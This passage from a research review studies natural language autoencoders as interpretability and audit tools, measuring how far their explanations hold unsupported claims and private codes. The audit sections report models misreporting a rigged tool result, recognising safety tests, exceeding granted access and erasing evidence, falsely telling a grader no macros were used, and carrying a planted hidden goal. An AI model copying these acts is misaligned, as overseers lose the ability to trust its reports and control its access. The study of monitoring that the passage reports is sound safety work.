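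| Warm start | Plausible claims after the warm start | Plausible claims at the end | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| Implausible summaries | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The implausible autoencoder made about a tenth as many plausible claims and lost only 0.02 in FVE, which is close to a direct demonstration of the argument. The result doesn't show that training pushes an honest verbalizer towards nonsense, because the usual penalty for moving away from the warm start would help preserve whatever style the verbalizer started with. But the ordinary autoencoder's claims also became less plausible as it trained.

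### Useful explanations made of unsupported claims

If false claims can carry information, an explanation could be both useful and mostly false. Lek and colleagues tested this by scoring usefulness, support in the source text and writing separately. The first judge, which scores usefulness, receives only the explanation. It answers questions about the passage in 12 classification tasks, such as its topic, sentiment or tense, picks the passage's real continuation from ten options, and predicts whether the model will answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. The second judge compares each claim with the passage, skipping predictions of later text and claims about hidden computation. The third checks for unclear, contradictory or repetitive writing. All three use the same language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

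They applied the judges to the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models:

| Target model | Correct classifications | Correct continuations | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the text these claims take up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
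| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

According to one passage, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen explanation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, his last name as Scott Gellell, and his full name as Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but a reader could still tell that the passage includes someone's real name, which is enough to answer many classification questions.

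To test whether the explanations convey more than the general topic, Lek and colleagues paired passages that share most of their words but differ in one answer, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They compared the probability that the judge assigned to the correct answer when given the right explanation with the probability when given the paired passage's explanation. The logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second would be zero if both explanations were equally helpful. Depending on the model, it was between 0.6 and 1.1 after the warm start and rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 during training. So the explanations come to carry details that distinguish similar passages, even though most of their claims are unsupported.

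As with the hotel review, this measure counts an accurate report of a model's mistake as an error. Such mistakes seem unlikely to account for more than three-quarters of all claims, and the model can't have believed all three different names for one man.

### Rising or flat

Lek and colleagues also trained their own autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B with the original method. Unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as reconstruction improved. An index that averages the two correlated with FVE at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Almost any two quantities that rise over a training run will correlate, so these figures don't show that better reconstruction causes false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, by contrast, found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

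The two studies differ in the models, the passages, the judge and the model that wrote the warm-start summaries. Lek and colleagues took their passages from classification datasets, and some are a single sentence. A short passage contains little that an explanation could correctly state, which could make the rate of unsupported claims higher throughout but wouldn't make it rise over time.

The mix of claims could contribute to the disagreement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that 36% of claims about themes and 76% of claims about details lacked support. If an autoencoder's explanations initially contained equal numbers of each, 56% of their claims would be unsupported. If training then made the explanations more specific, so that four-fifths of the claims were about details, the figure would rise to 68% even if each kind of claim stayed as reliable as before. Scoring the same explanations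 with both methods would show how much of the disagreement comes from measurement.

Other results don't settle the question. The explanations from Zhang and Turner's ordinary autoencoder became less plausible during training, which agrees with Lek and colleagues. Bazzani and Mossing write that all their evaluations improved over the first 100 updates, apparently including the accuracy of claims about the text. But their accuracy score counts only claims that a judge marked correct or incorrect, while Lek and colleagues also count claims that the text neither supports nor contradicts.

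### A true explanation that earns nothing

Lek and colleagues point out a weakness on the other side, where training gives no reward to an explanation that is true and informative. The activation $h$ and the reconstructor's prediction $u$ both have length 1, so

$$\lVert h - u \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,h \cdot u.$$

An explanation usually fits many activations. If $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that the text $z$ fits, the smallest expected error that any reconstructor can achieve is

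$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z) \rVert.$$

The best possible score therefore depends only on the average.

Their example has four equally likely activations: right $(1,0)$, left $(-1,0)$, up $(0,1)$ and down $(0,-1)$. The four average to zero, and without an explanation the smallest expected error is 2. The explanation "horizontal" correctly rules out up and down, but right and left also average to zero, so the smallest expected error is still 2. If the reconstructor guesses $(1,0)$, for example, its error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half.

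The explanation "right or up" also rules out two of the four possibilities, but its average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which has a length of 0.71, and the smallest expected error falls to 0.59. Both explanations carry one bit of information, but only the one whose remaining possibilities lie near each other earns a higher reward. Perfect cancellation is a special case, but partial cancellation is probably common, since a general statement such as "the user is upset" fits very different activations.

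### Rewarding what an explanation rules out

Flow-NLA, the alternative that Lek and colleagues propose, gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation along with the text. The blurred copy is

$$x = a h + b\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. The reconstructor uses the text to work out which part of $x$ is noise, and the verbalizer earns more the better this goes.

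In the four-direction example, suppose the true activation points right, at $(1,0)$, and the noise is 0.6 times as strong as the signal. Suppose also that the blurred copy, after division by $a$, is at $(0.55, 0.5)$, almost as close to up as to right. Without an explanation, the best estimate is about $(0.48, 0.41)$, with a squared error of 0.44. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up, so the best estimate becomes $(0.91, 0)$ and the error falls to 0.01. A reconstructor that treated the false explanation "vertical" as true would estimate about $(0, 0.88)$, with an error of 1.78.

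The full reward adds up the errors over many levels of noise:

$$R(h,z) = -\frac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}(x, \lambda, z)\rVert^2\, d\lambda, \qquad \lambda = \log\frac{a^2}{b^2},$$

where $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise. When the copy is almost clean, the text adds nothing, and when it is almost pure noise, only the average matters, so most of the useful signal comes from the levels in between. In the example, "horizontal" now earns about 0.69 more than an uninformative text. That is the natural logarithm of 2, or exactly one bit.

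Lek and colleagues trained both versions on three models:

| Target model | Training | Correct classifications | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | original | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | original | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
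| Apertus-v1.5-8B | original | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA kept the explanations about as useful while reducing the rate of unsupported claims. Most of the benefit came from keeping that rate from rising, as it stayed near or slightly below its level after the warm start. Even the best of these autoencoders made unsupported claims 61% of the time.

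The new reward doesn't measure truth either. The reconstructor learns what words mean from the verbalizer's texts. If the verbalizer always wrote "vertical" for horizontal activations, the reconstructor would learn that "vertical" means horizontal, and the false word would receive full reward. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that Flow-NLA may still reward unsupported wording. Flow-NLA also differs from the original method in other ways, such as scoring explanations with a running average of the reconstructor's weights, so they caution against crediting the whole improvement to the new objective.

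### True accounts against nearly identical false ones

Someone who uses an explanation to check on a model has to decide which of several competing claims is true. Training never requires this, because the reconstructor only has to recover one activation from one text. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Kevin Denamganaï separates *identification*, which is recovering the right activation, from *discrimination*, which is distinguishing a true account of that activation from a false one. Denamganaï tests both on the autoencoder released for Qwen2.5-7B.

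The reconstructor takes the place of a human reader. It turns each candidate text into a vector, and the chosen text is the one whose vector is closest in direction to the real activation. Using the reconstructor favours the autoencoder, because a person can't see the activation and did not train alongside the verbalizer. For each of 40 conversations, Denamganaï compared the verbalizer's explanation with eight explanations of other conversations. The correct explanation was closer to the activation in all 320 comparisons.

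In the harder test, a language model changed one claim in the explanation and left almost all the wording alone, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright" in an explanation of a conversation about trademark compliance. A judge discarded edits that did not really change the meaning, about half of those with a single changed claim. The original explanation won 60.2% of comparisons with the remaining edits, where guessing would give 50%. With only 35 conversations, the 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the result may be no better than chance. When Denamganaï swapped single words mechanically, without making sure that a claim became false, the original won between 48% and 51% of comparisons. The difference hints that the reconstructor responds slightly to truth.

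The angles between the vectors show why the response is so weak. The reconstruction from the original explanation was already 22 degrees away from the activation. Falsifying one claim increased this error by only 0.06 degrees on average, while light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. Rewording the explanation therefore worsened the reconstruction more than making one of its claims false.

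The harder test assumes that the verbalizer's own explanation is true, which is a serious problem. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the claims from the autoencoder released for this model were unsupported or contradicted, though on different texts. When an edit replaces one false claim with another, there is no reason to expect the original to win more than half the time. If half of the edited claims were already false, an overall result of 60% would mean that the original won about 70% of the comparisons in which it was true. Repeating the test with only the claims that the conversation supports would give a fairer figure.

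The test also covers only facts about the conversation. Denamganaï leaves open whether an autoencoder would do better or worse with claims about what a model plans or intends.

### How little depends on a single claim

Hiskias Dingeto ran a similar audit in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. A language model changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in explanations from the Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder. The reconstruction score runs from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match, and the explanations averaged 0.84. Only 2.1% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05.

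This figure is a lower bound. In a control with a topic that the activation was known to encode, the method detected the topic only 28% of the time. An explanation that repeats a detail may also score almost as well when only one mention changes. But the content words matter together. The score kept 89% of its value after a paraphrase, 37% after the words were shuffled, and 4% after Dingeto masked the content words. The reconstructor seems to rely on the explanation's overall subject, to which each detail contributes very little.

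Much of the missing detail may not be in the activation. After correction for chance, probes recovered specific facts about the text with an accuracy of about 6%, compared with 18% for its general subject. Choosing the most truthful of five explanations lowered the rate of false claims only from 75% to 69%. A verbalizer that has learned to write specific explanations will make up details when the activation holds a subject but few specifics.

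### Private codes in invented stories

Dingeto also trained autoencoders on small language models that had learned only from stories built on a template. Each story has a character, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activation comes from a point after the character, place and object but before the rest, so what it could possibly contain is known exactly. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The explanation scored 0.94:

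| Word in the explanation | Correct word | Fall in the score when the word changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false words and hardly at all on the true one. "Paint" can't be a mistaken report of the activity, because the model had not yet reached that activity. The verbalizer and the reconstructor were evidently using these words as a private code. Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never been given this verbalizer's texts, the share of coded words that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True words kept their effect, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse.

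This shows that the training objective can produce a code made of false statements that would survive the paraphrasing and translation Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used as checks. It is weak evidence that the released autoencoders have such a code. A template with five slots and a few dozen words makes a shared code easy to learn, and large models start with a much better grasp of English. Denamganaï found that when an outside model rewrote explanations, the typical reconstruction moved by only 2% of the distance to the explanation of another conversation. He also cites Audrey Anurin's finding that one model's explanations remain usable by another model's reconstructor, although the swap loses 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Some of that gain may therefore depend on conventions specific to a particular pair of models, but much of it carries over.

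### Changing the model instead of the verbalizer

Rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affect the reconstruction did not help. The reward rose because the verbalizer learned to merge its sentences, while the audit of individual claims showed no improvement. Dingeto therefore proposes RECAP, which changes the target model. During the model's own training, small linear classifiers try to read chosen facts from its activations, and their errors count towards the loss:

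$$L = L_{\text{language}} + w\,L_{\text{classifiers}}.$$

This pushes the model to keep those facts in an easily readable form. In the story models, newly trained verbalizers then reported the chosen facts correctly almost every time. No codes appeared, and the language loss rose by only 0.001.

The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, with 64 chosen words. The share of words in the explanation that occurred in the text rose from 6% to about 45%. False words that affected the reconstruction became less common but did not disappear. Probes did much better than the verbalizer, separating its true claims from its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. Their AUROC was still 0.95 when Dingeto replaced true words with the false ones that best preserved the reconstruction score, while probes on the ordinary model fell to chance.

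RECAP gives up much of what makes a free-form explanation attractive. It protects only facts that someone chose in advance, and for those facts a probe is more reliable than the text. It brought no improvement for words outside the chosen set, and its effect mostly vanished within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers. It also concerns only what an activation stores, and Dingeto notes that a model may keep the chosen facts readable without using them.

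### The same text with different secrets

The strongest evidence in favour of autoencoders comes from models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the same four released autoencoders whose explanations Lek and colleagues had found to contain many unsupported claims. They fine-tuned three versions of each of the four target models, one for each secret word ("moon", "ship" and "snow"), and left the verbalizers unchanged.

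The prompts asked for the secret and contained none of the three words, so for a given target model, all three versions processed the same prompt. The explanations named the version's own word at 12% to 25% of positions in these prompts and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. Because the prompt and the verbalizer were the same each time, neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can produce this difference, and the word must have come from the activations.

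This result is compatible with the argument that reconstruction doesn't guarantee truth. Training for reconstruction can teach a verbalizer to report something true that isn't in the text, even if it also invents a great deal. The verbalizers mentioned the right word at least four times as often as a wrong one, so repeated mentions of a word are good evidence that it is the secret. But the secret is a single common word that affects everything these models write about. The experiment doesn't test whether an explanation correctly describes what the model does with the word, or whether the reconstruction score could have helped identify the explanations that named it.

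### What improves with longer training

Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model has but can't report well. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age from blog posts, the period of an old book from an extract, and a writer's native language from an English essay, using essays by writers with nine different native languages. They removed documents that gave the answer away. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate when it read the autoencoder's explanations of its activations than when it read the document.

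So the explanations contain true information that the model could not state when asked directly. This information can also be inferred from the document, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when given only the document. The warm start may also have helped, because the verbalizer could have learned to comment on style and period from the summaries, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote. Training an ordinary copy of Qwen3-8B on the same summaries, with the documents as input, would show how much the summaries matter.

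They then continued their evaluations through 500 training updates, averaging the results over 12 runs. After the early improvement, the explanations kept getting better at naming secret words and concepts the researchers had injected into the activations. They stopped improving at revealing a blogger's age, and got worse at revealing a book's period and at naming a plausible method behind the model's answer to a mathematics problem, even though the reconstruction reward kept rising. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that these abilities declined because the information is in the activation but contributes little to the reconstruction, so other content replaces it. A developer who chose the autoencoder with the best reconstruction score would therefore choose a worse one for some purposes.

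They also tried rewarding truth directly. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each explanation with the passage and with four continuations written by the target model, then scored the explanation's accuracy from 1 to 9. This score accounted for about half of the variation in the reward. Fifty such updates at the end of training made the claims substantially more accurate, and the only clear decline was in detecting injected concepts.

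Using the truth reward throughout training also reduced false claims, but it made the explanations vague. For a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary autoencoder wrongly mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The one trained with the truth reward described an academic event in a "likely university setting", which is more accurate but less specific.

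The judge can check an explanation only against text. It is instructed to give neither credit nor penalty for claims about the model's inner state, so the reward can't make those claims more truthful. The judge can also penalize an accurate report of a model's mistake. Lek and colleagues decided against using the source text as a training signal because they expected it to bias explanations away from what a verbalizer can extract from the activation alone.

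## Whether the explanations help to audit a model and predict its behaviour

A partly false explanation can still be useful to someone who can check it. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to investigate some of the model's odd behaviours and to look for signs that it recognised safety tests. This was part of an *audit*, an investigation of whether a model has unwanted behaviours or goals. The model's *system card*, a document about its abilities and safety tests, describes the wider assessment, which also covered sabotage and reward hacking (cheating on tasks to score well) (Anthropic, 2026).

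### Two odd behaviours of Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a message written entirely in English. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their verbalizer on one such conversation, the explanations kept describing the user as a non-native speaker whose first language was Russian. The message contained the word "vodka", but the references to Russian began before it, and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed it to "champagne".

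They then counted the names of languages in the explanations for five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. The language of the eventual reply appeared well before the model wrote anything in it, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not, and they later found such examples.

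The training examples are strong evidence because they exist independently of what the verbalizer wrote. Retraining the model without them would show whether they caused the behaviour. The examples are weaker evidence that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker, since it could have learned to switch languages after certain cues without representing anything about the user.

In the other case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report results accurately. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the problem and later relied on that answer instead of the tool's. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported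 the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

They checked this with *attribution graphs*, which estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, before the tool returned anything. The tool's result also influenced the final answer, but less strongly. This supports the account of where the number came from, but it doesn't settle whether the model meant to deceive, since that conclusion depends on which tokens' explanations mentioned deception.

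Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether these causes could be guessed without the explanations. They described four behaviours from the autoencoder paper to two older Claude models, without giving the causes, and asked for five hypotheses each time. The behaviours were the two cases above, the rhyming couplet, and a problem that Opus 4.6 kept answering wrongly even though its own working led to the right answer. For every behaviour, both models included the published cause in their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. For the language switching, Opus 4.1 guessed the faulty training data first in 9 of 10 attempts and Opus 4.5 in 3 of 10.

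The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, so they may have included clues without meaning to. An investigator given a list of five guesses would also still have to work out which one is right. But the result suggests that the autoencoder mainly helped in these cases by making one fairly obvious hypothesis look more likely than the others.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

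A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle when it is given information that he is going to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the verbalizer produced the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

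To measure this *evaluation awareness*, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated an explanation for each. A language model graded the explanations, and a transcript counted as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 explanations did. "This is a safety evaluation context" counted, and so did "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question", because GPQA is a set of difficult science questions used to test models. "Indian chemistry exam format" did not count, because it only describes the kind of question. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

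They tested the measure in three ways. The simplest was to compare 16 evaluations with real use. The measure flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this as the rough noise level. Measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Anthropic reports awareness of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% in conversations on its public website.

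A single explanation is enough to flag a transcript, so the measure is sensitive to rare errors. If errors are independent and affect 1 explanation in 1,000, they will cause about 5% of transcripts to be flagged. At 1 in 200, this rises to 22%. The low figures for real conversations show that errors are rare there, but the verbalizer could easily mention a test falsely more often when the text looks like one.

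The researchers also steered the model with a vector made from its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched prompt without that statement. On all six evaluations they tried, measured awareness rose when they added the vector and fell when they subtracted it. The increase isn't very surprising, because the verbalizer receives activations that contain the vector. The decrease is more informative, since it suggests that the explanations had depended on something in the activations along that direction.

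Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice question about an unknown compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness was lower or unchanged on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

This pattern would appear if the explanations reflect the model's own suspicion, but also if the verbalizer recovers the gist of the prompt and recognises a typical exam question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a verbalizer is less able to draw such conclusions because it receives only one activation. They prefer this to asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation, because the model could then combine cues it hadn't combined earlier, or lie. A useful control would be to give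 an ordinary model the text up to each sampled token, have it write an explanation in the same style, and grade the results the same way.

The blackmail test was an exception, with the autoencoder detecting *less* awareness than the model's text revealed. It was also the only evaluation in which the text mentioned a possible test more than 5% of the time. One reason for the shortfall is that the 50 tokens came from responses several thousand tokens long, so they usually missed the relevant passage. But even the explanations for tokens right next to an explicit statement of suspicion didn't mention it. The method can therefore miss awareness that the model states, and may miss unspoken awareness just as easily.

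For these reasons, the researchers recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. A score of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested, or that it believes this 20% of the time. The choice of 50 tokens was arbitrary, and using more would raise the score. The measure also doesn't show whether the suspicion affected the model's behaviour, which is what someone relying on a safety test most needs to know.

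### Uses in later audits

During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the autoencoder's explanations suggested that the model was reasoning about how its work would be graded. In one example, the model used a macro although the instructions ruled them out, then added a line to its script saying it had used none. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the explanations described this line as a trick to mislead a grader. The script alone shows that the line is false. The explanations add a motive, but a person reading the script might guess the same motive, and so might a verbalizer.

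Bazzani and Mossing describe a more serious case, in which an early version of the same model gave itself more access to a system than it was allowed, then removed the evidence. The explanations described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers also used autoencoders to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned.

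Nobody knows the correct answer in these cases. Karvonen and colleagues looked at how the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 use interpretability tools on such questions, including whether a model has negative emotions that it doesn't express. They note that most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools. The next two kinds of test have known answers.

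### Finding a hidden motive

In an *auditing game*, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and an auditor has to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model that Samuel Marks and colleagues had made from Claude Haiku 3.5. Its hidden goal concerns *reward models*, the networks that score a language model's responses during training.

The model organism first learned from invented documents about a University of Oxford study, which supposedly found 52 biases that all reward models share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases without revealing why. For example, it puts chocolate in an omelette because it has learned that a reward model would give the recipe a higher score.

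The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model organism and, depending on the condition, use a natural language autoencoder, use a sparse autoencoder or search the training data. It won only if its report established that the model knew of reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. Listing odd habits such as the chocolate was not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Two of the researchers had adjusted its instructions until its grades for 22 reports matched their own. They had also added a rule crediting evidence from inside the model, because an earlier version of the instructions had mainly credited evidence from training data.

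According to Anthropic, auditors with the autoencoder but no training data won 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without the autoencoder, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditing agent got the model to show one of its habits, then found an explanation that linked the habit to known biases of reward models. The sparse autoencoder revealed individual habits, such as the one involving chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

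The autoencoder also helped when auditors could search all the training data. It didn't help when they could search only the data from the first stage, because a search for "reward model" found the invented documents almost immediately. Auditors did better with this smaller collection than with all the data, apparently because they expected bad behaviour to come from later training and searched the later data first. The autoencoder didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits auditors found in any of the conditions.

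A 12% to 15% success rate is low for a single attempt, but repeated attempts could still be useful. If attempts are independent, ten of them would include at least one success 72% to 80% of the time. The auditor would still have to recognise any correct reports among the ten, which the game doesn't test.

The researchers also had an advantage that a real auditor would lack. They trained the autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work on this model organism had found a feature for reward-model biases. The awareness tests and most of the other Claude experiments used a layer two-thirds of the way through. When autoencoders were trained at that depth on this model organism, their explanations mentioned specific biases but not reward models, so an auditor who followed the usual practice would probably have missed the root cause.

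The verbalizer began as a copy of the model organism, so it had also learned about the invented study. It could have detected a chocolate omelette in an activation and added the link to reward models from what it had learned. The difference between layers is evidence against this, since the verbalizer for the later layer had learned about the study too but didn't make the link. A verbalizer made from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 would be a stricter control. For an audit, it may not matter much whether the link comes from the activation or the verbalizer, because either way it reveals what the model has learned. The source does matter for finding out what the model was computing when it wrote the recipe.

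### Predicting the effect of a change to the prompt

Karvonen and colleagues tested the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their method, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), starts with real conversations between users and chatbots. The target model answers each prompt 30 times, and another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out surprising behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt, usually in 10 to 15 ways for the test data, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs in 30 new answers. A final check removes investigations whose experiments don't support their conclusion.

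In one case, a script defined a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 11, but 26 of 30 answers from Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 answers contained this mistake. The function still worked as before, so the original names had led the model to the wrong answer.

Each experiment can be turned into a claim that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues count the claim as true if the measured rate changed by at least 50 points and false if it changed by at most 15, and they discard the cases in between. The claim about renaming the parameters is true because the rate changed by 83 points. One false claim is that removing the surrounding code would stop the mistake. The false claims are plausible because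 the agent considered them worth testing.

They also removed a claim if its cause was vague, its edit changed several things at once, or another agent couldn't reproduce its result. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, received the transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also use one tool up to five times. It could ask an activation oracle questions about part of the transcript, or request the output of a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder at up to 32 tokens per use. It couldn't edit the prompt or steer the model, because that would have amounted to running the experiment. The table gives each predictor's AUROC for the claims about Gemma:

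| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also didn't help with Qwen3-8B, whether or not it reasoned before answering. Nor did they help with the full set of claims before filtering. Allowing more tool calls or more tokens made no difference. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 work overnight on better prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

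The predictor did use the tools' output. In one case, when recommending a model for a chatbot, Gemma had chosen one that can't write text. The predictor had to estimate the probability that adding a requirement to answer in natural language would change this recommendation. It lowered its estimate from 50% to 25% because none of the explanations mentioned whether a model can write text. Lowering it was correct, since the added requirement did not change the recommendation.

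Explanations could also mislead the predictor. When a user asked what goals people set on a streaming site, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The explanations described famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. With the transcript alone, the predictor had leaned towards the correct answer.

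The autoencoder's explanations led the predictor to forecast no effect more often. The predictor's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

The explanations usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour itself, but almost never connected them. For 479 true claims, Karvonen and colleagues had a language model search the explanations for an explicit statement that one caused the other. It found such a statement for only 3 claims (0.6%). When it searched the explanations of every token in the transcript, not just those the predictor had requested, it found one for only 1.2%. Weaker clues were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the predictions from the transcript improved the AUROC by only 0.001.

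### Training a model to predict itself

Karvonen and colleagues also used their experiments to train models. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer yes or no to roughly 37,000 claims about its own behaviour. They trained Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on about 40,000 claims that it had produced by investigating itself.

Both improved substantially on new claims, including claims about a different kind of conversation, and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 working from the transcript. The training also improved predictions about planted hints, which were not in the training data. Before training, Qwen3-8B nearly always predicted that removing a hint would change its answer. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of cases where a user's opinion had changed its verdict and in 9% of cases where it hadn't, compared with 67% and 12% for Opus 4.8. On exam questions, however, the trained model was wrong in 53%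 of the cases where the hint made no difference, compared with 10% for Opus 4.8.

To test whether this ability depends on privileged information, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and on claims about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Belinda Li and colleagues had found an advantage for self-prediction in the same two models when they used planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this advantage may be fragile, or that it takes more training to appear when the task is more varied.

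Teaching the models to write out the causes of their behaviour worked less well. Their explanations helped weak observers to predict the effects of edits, but made strong observers' predictions worse, because the models confidently described specific effects that were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations did help observers, but they studied decisions about structured records, where an observer has far fewer possible causes to consider than in a long conversation.

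### Working that a model does not write down

Explanations could also be useful if they revealed a model's internal reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing mention that Hu and Greenblatt tested this in 2026 with mathematics problems that a model must answer without writing out any working.

One experiment of this kind used about 900 competition problems and the released autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. The verbalizer received the activation at the last token before the answer. Gemma solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems. For those 45, 84% of the explanations mentioned Gemma's answer, but only 42% made clear which of the numbers mentioned was the answer. Only 16% contained anything like a coherent line of reasoning. For the 78 problems that Gemma got wrong, the explanations never made its answer clear, and only one contained coherent reasoning. Llama's results were similar,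 and Qwen's were much worse.

The best explanation of a mistake concerned a problem about powers of two. Gemma answered 561, and the explanation mentioned Carmichael numbers, a class of composite numbers of which 561 is the smallest. Editing this idea out of the explanation and steering with the difference made Gemma give the correct answer, 6. The controls weaken this evidence. Steering vectors from other problems also corrected the answer 17% of the time, and Claude Opus guessed the mistake from the problem and the wrong answer alone.

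In another control, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented explanations from the problem statements. The best of ten invented explanations let the reconstructor recover the activation as well as the real explanation did. The reasoning in the real explanations could therefore be the verbalizer's guess at how someone would solve the problem.

### Why the tools helped in one test and not in the other

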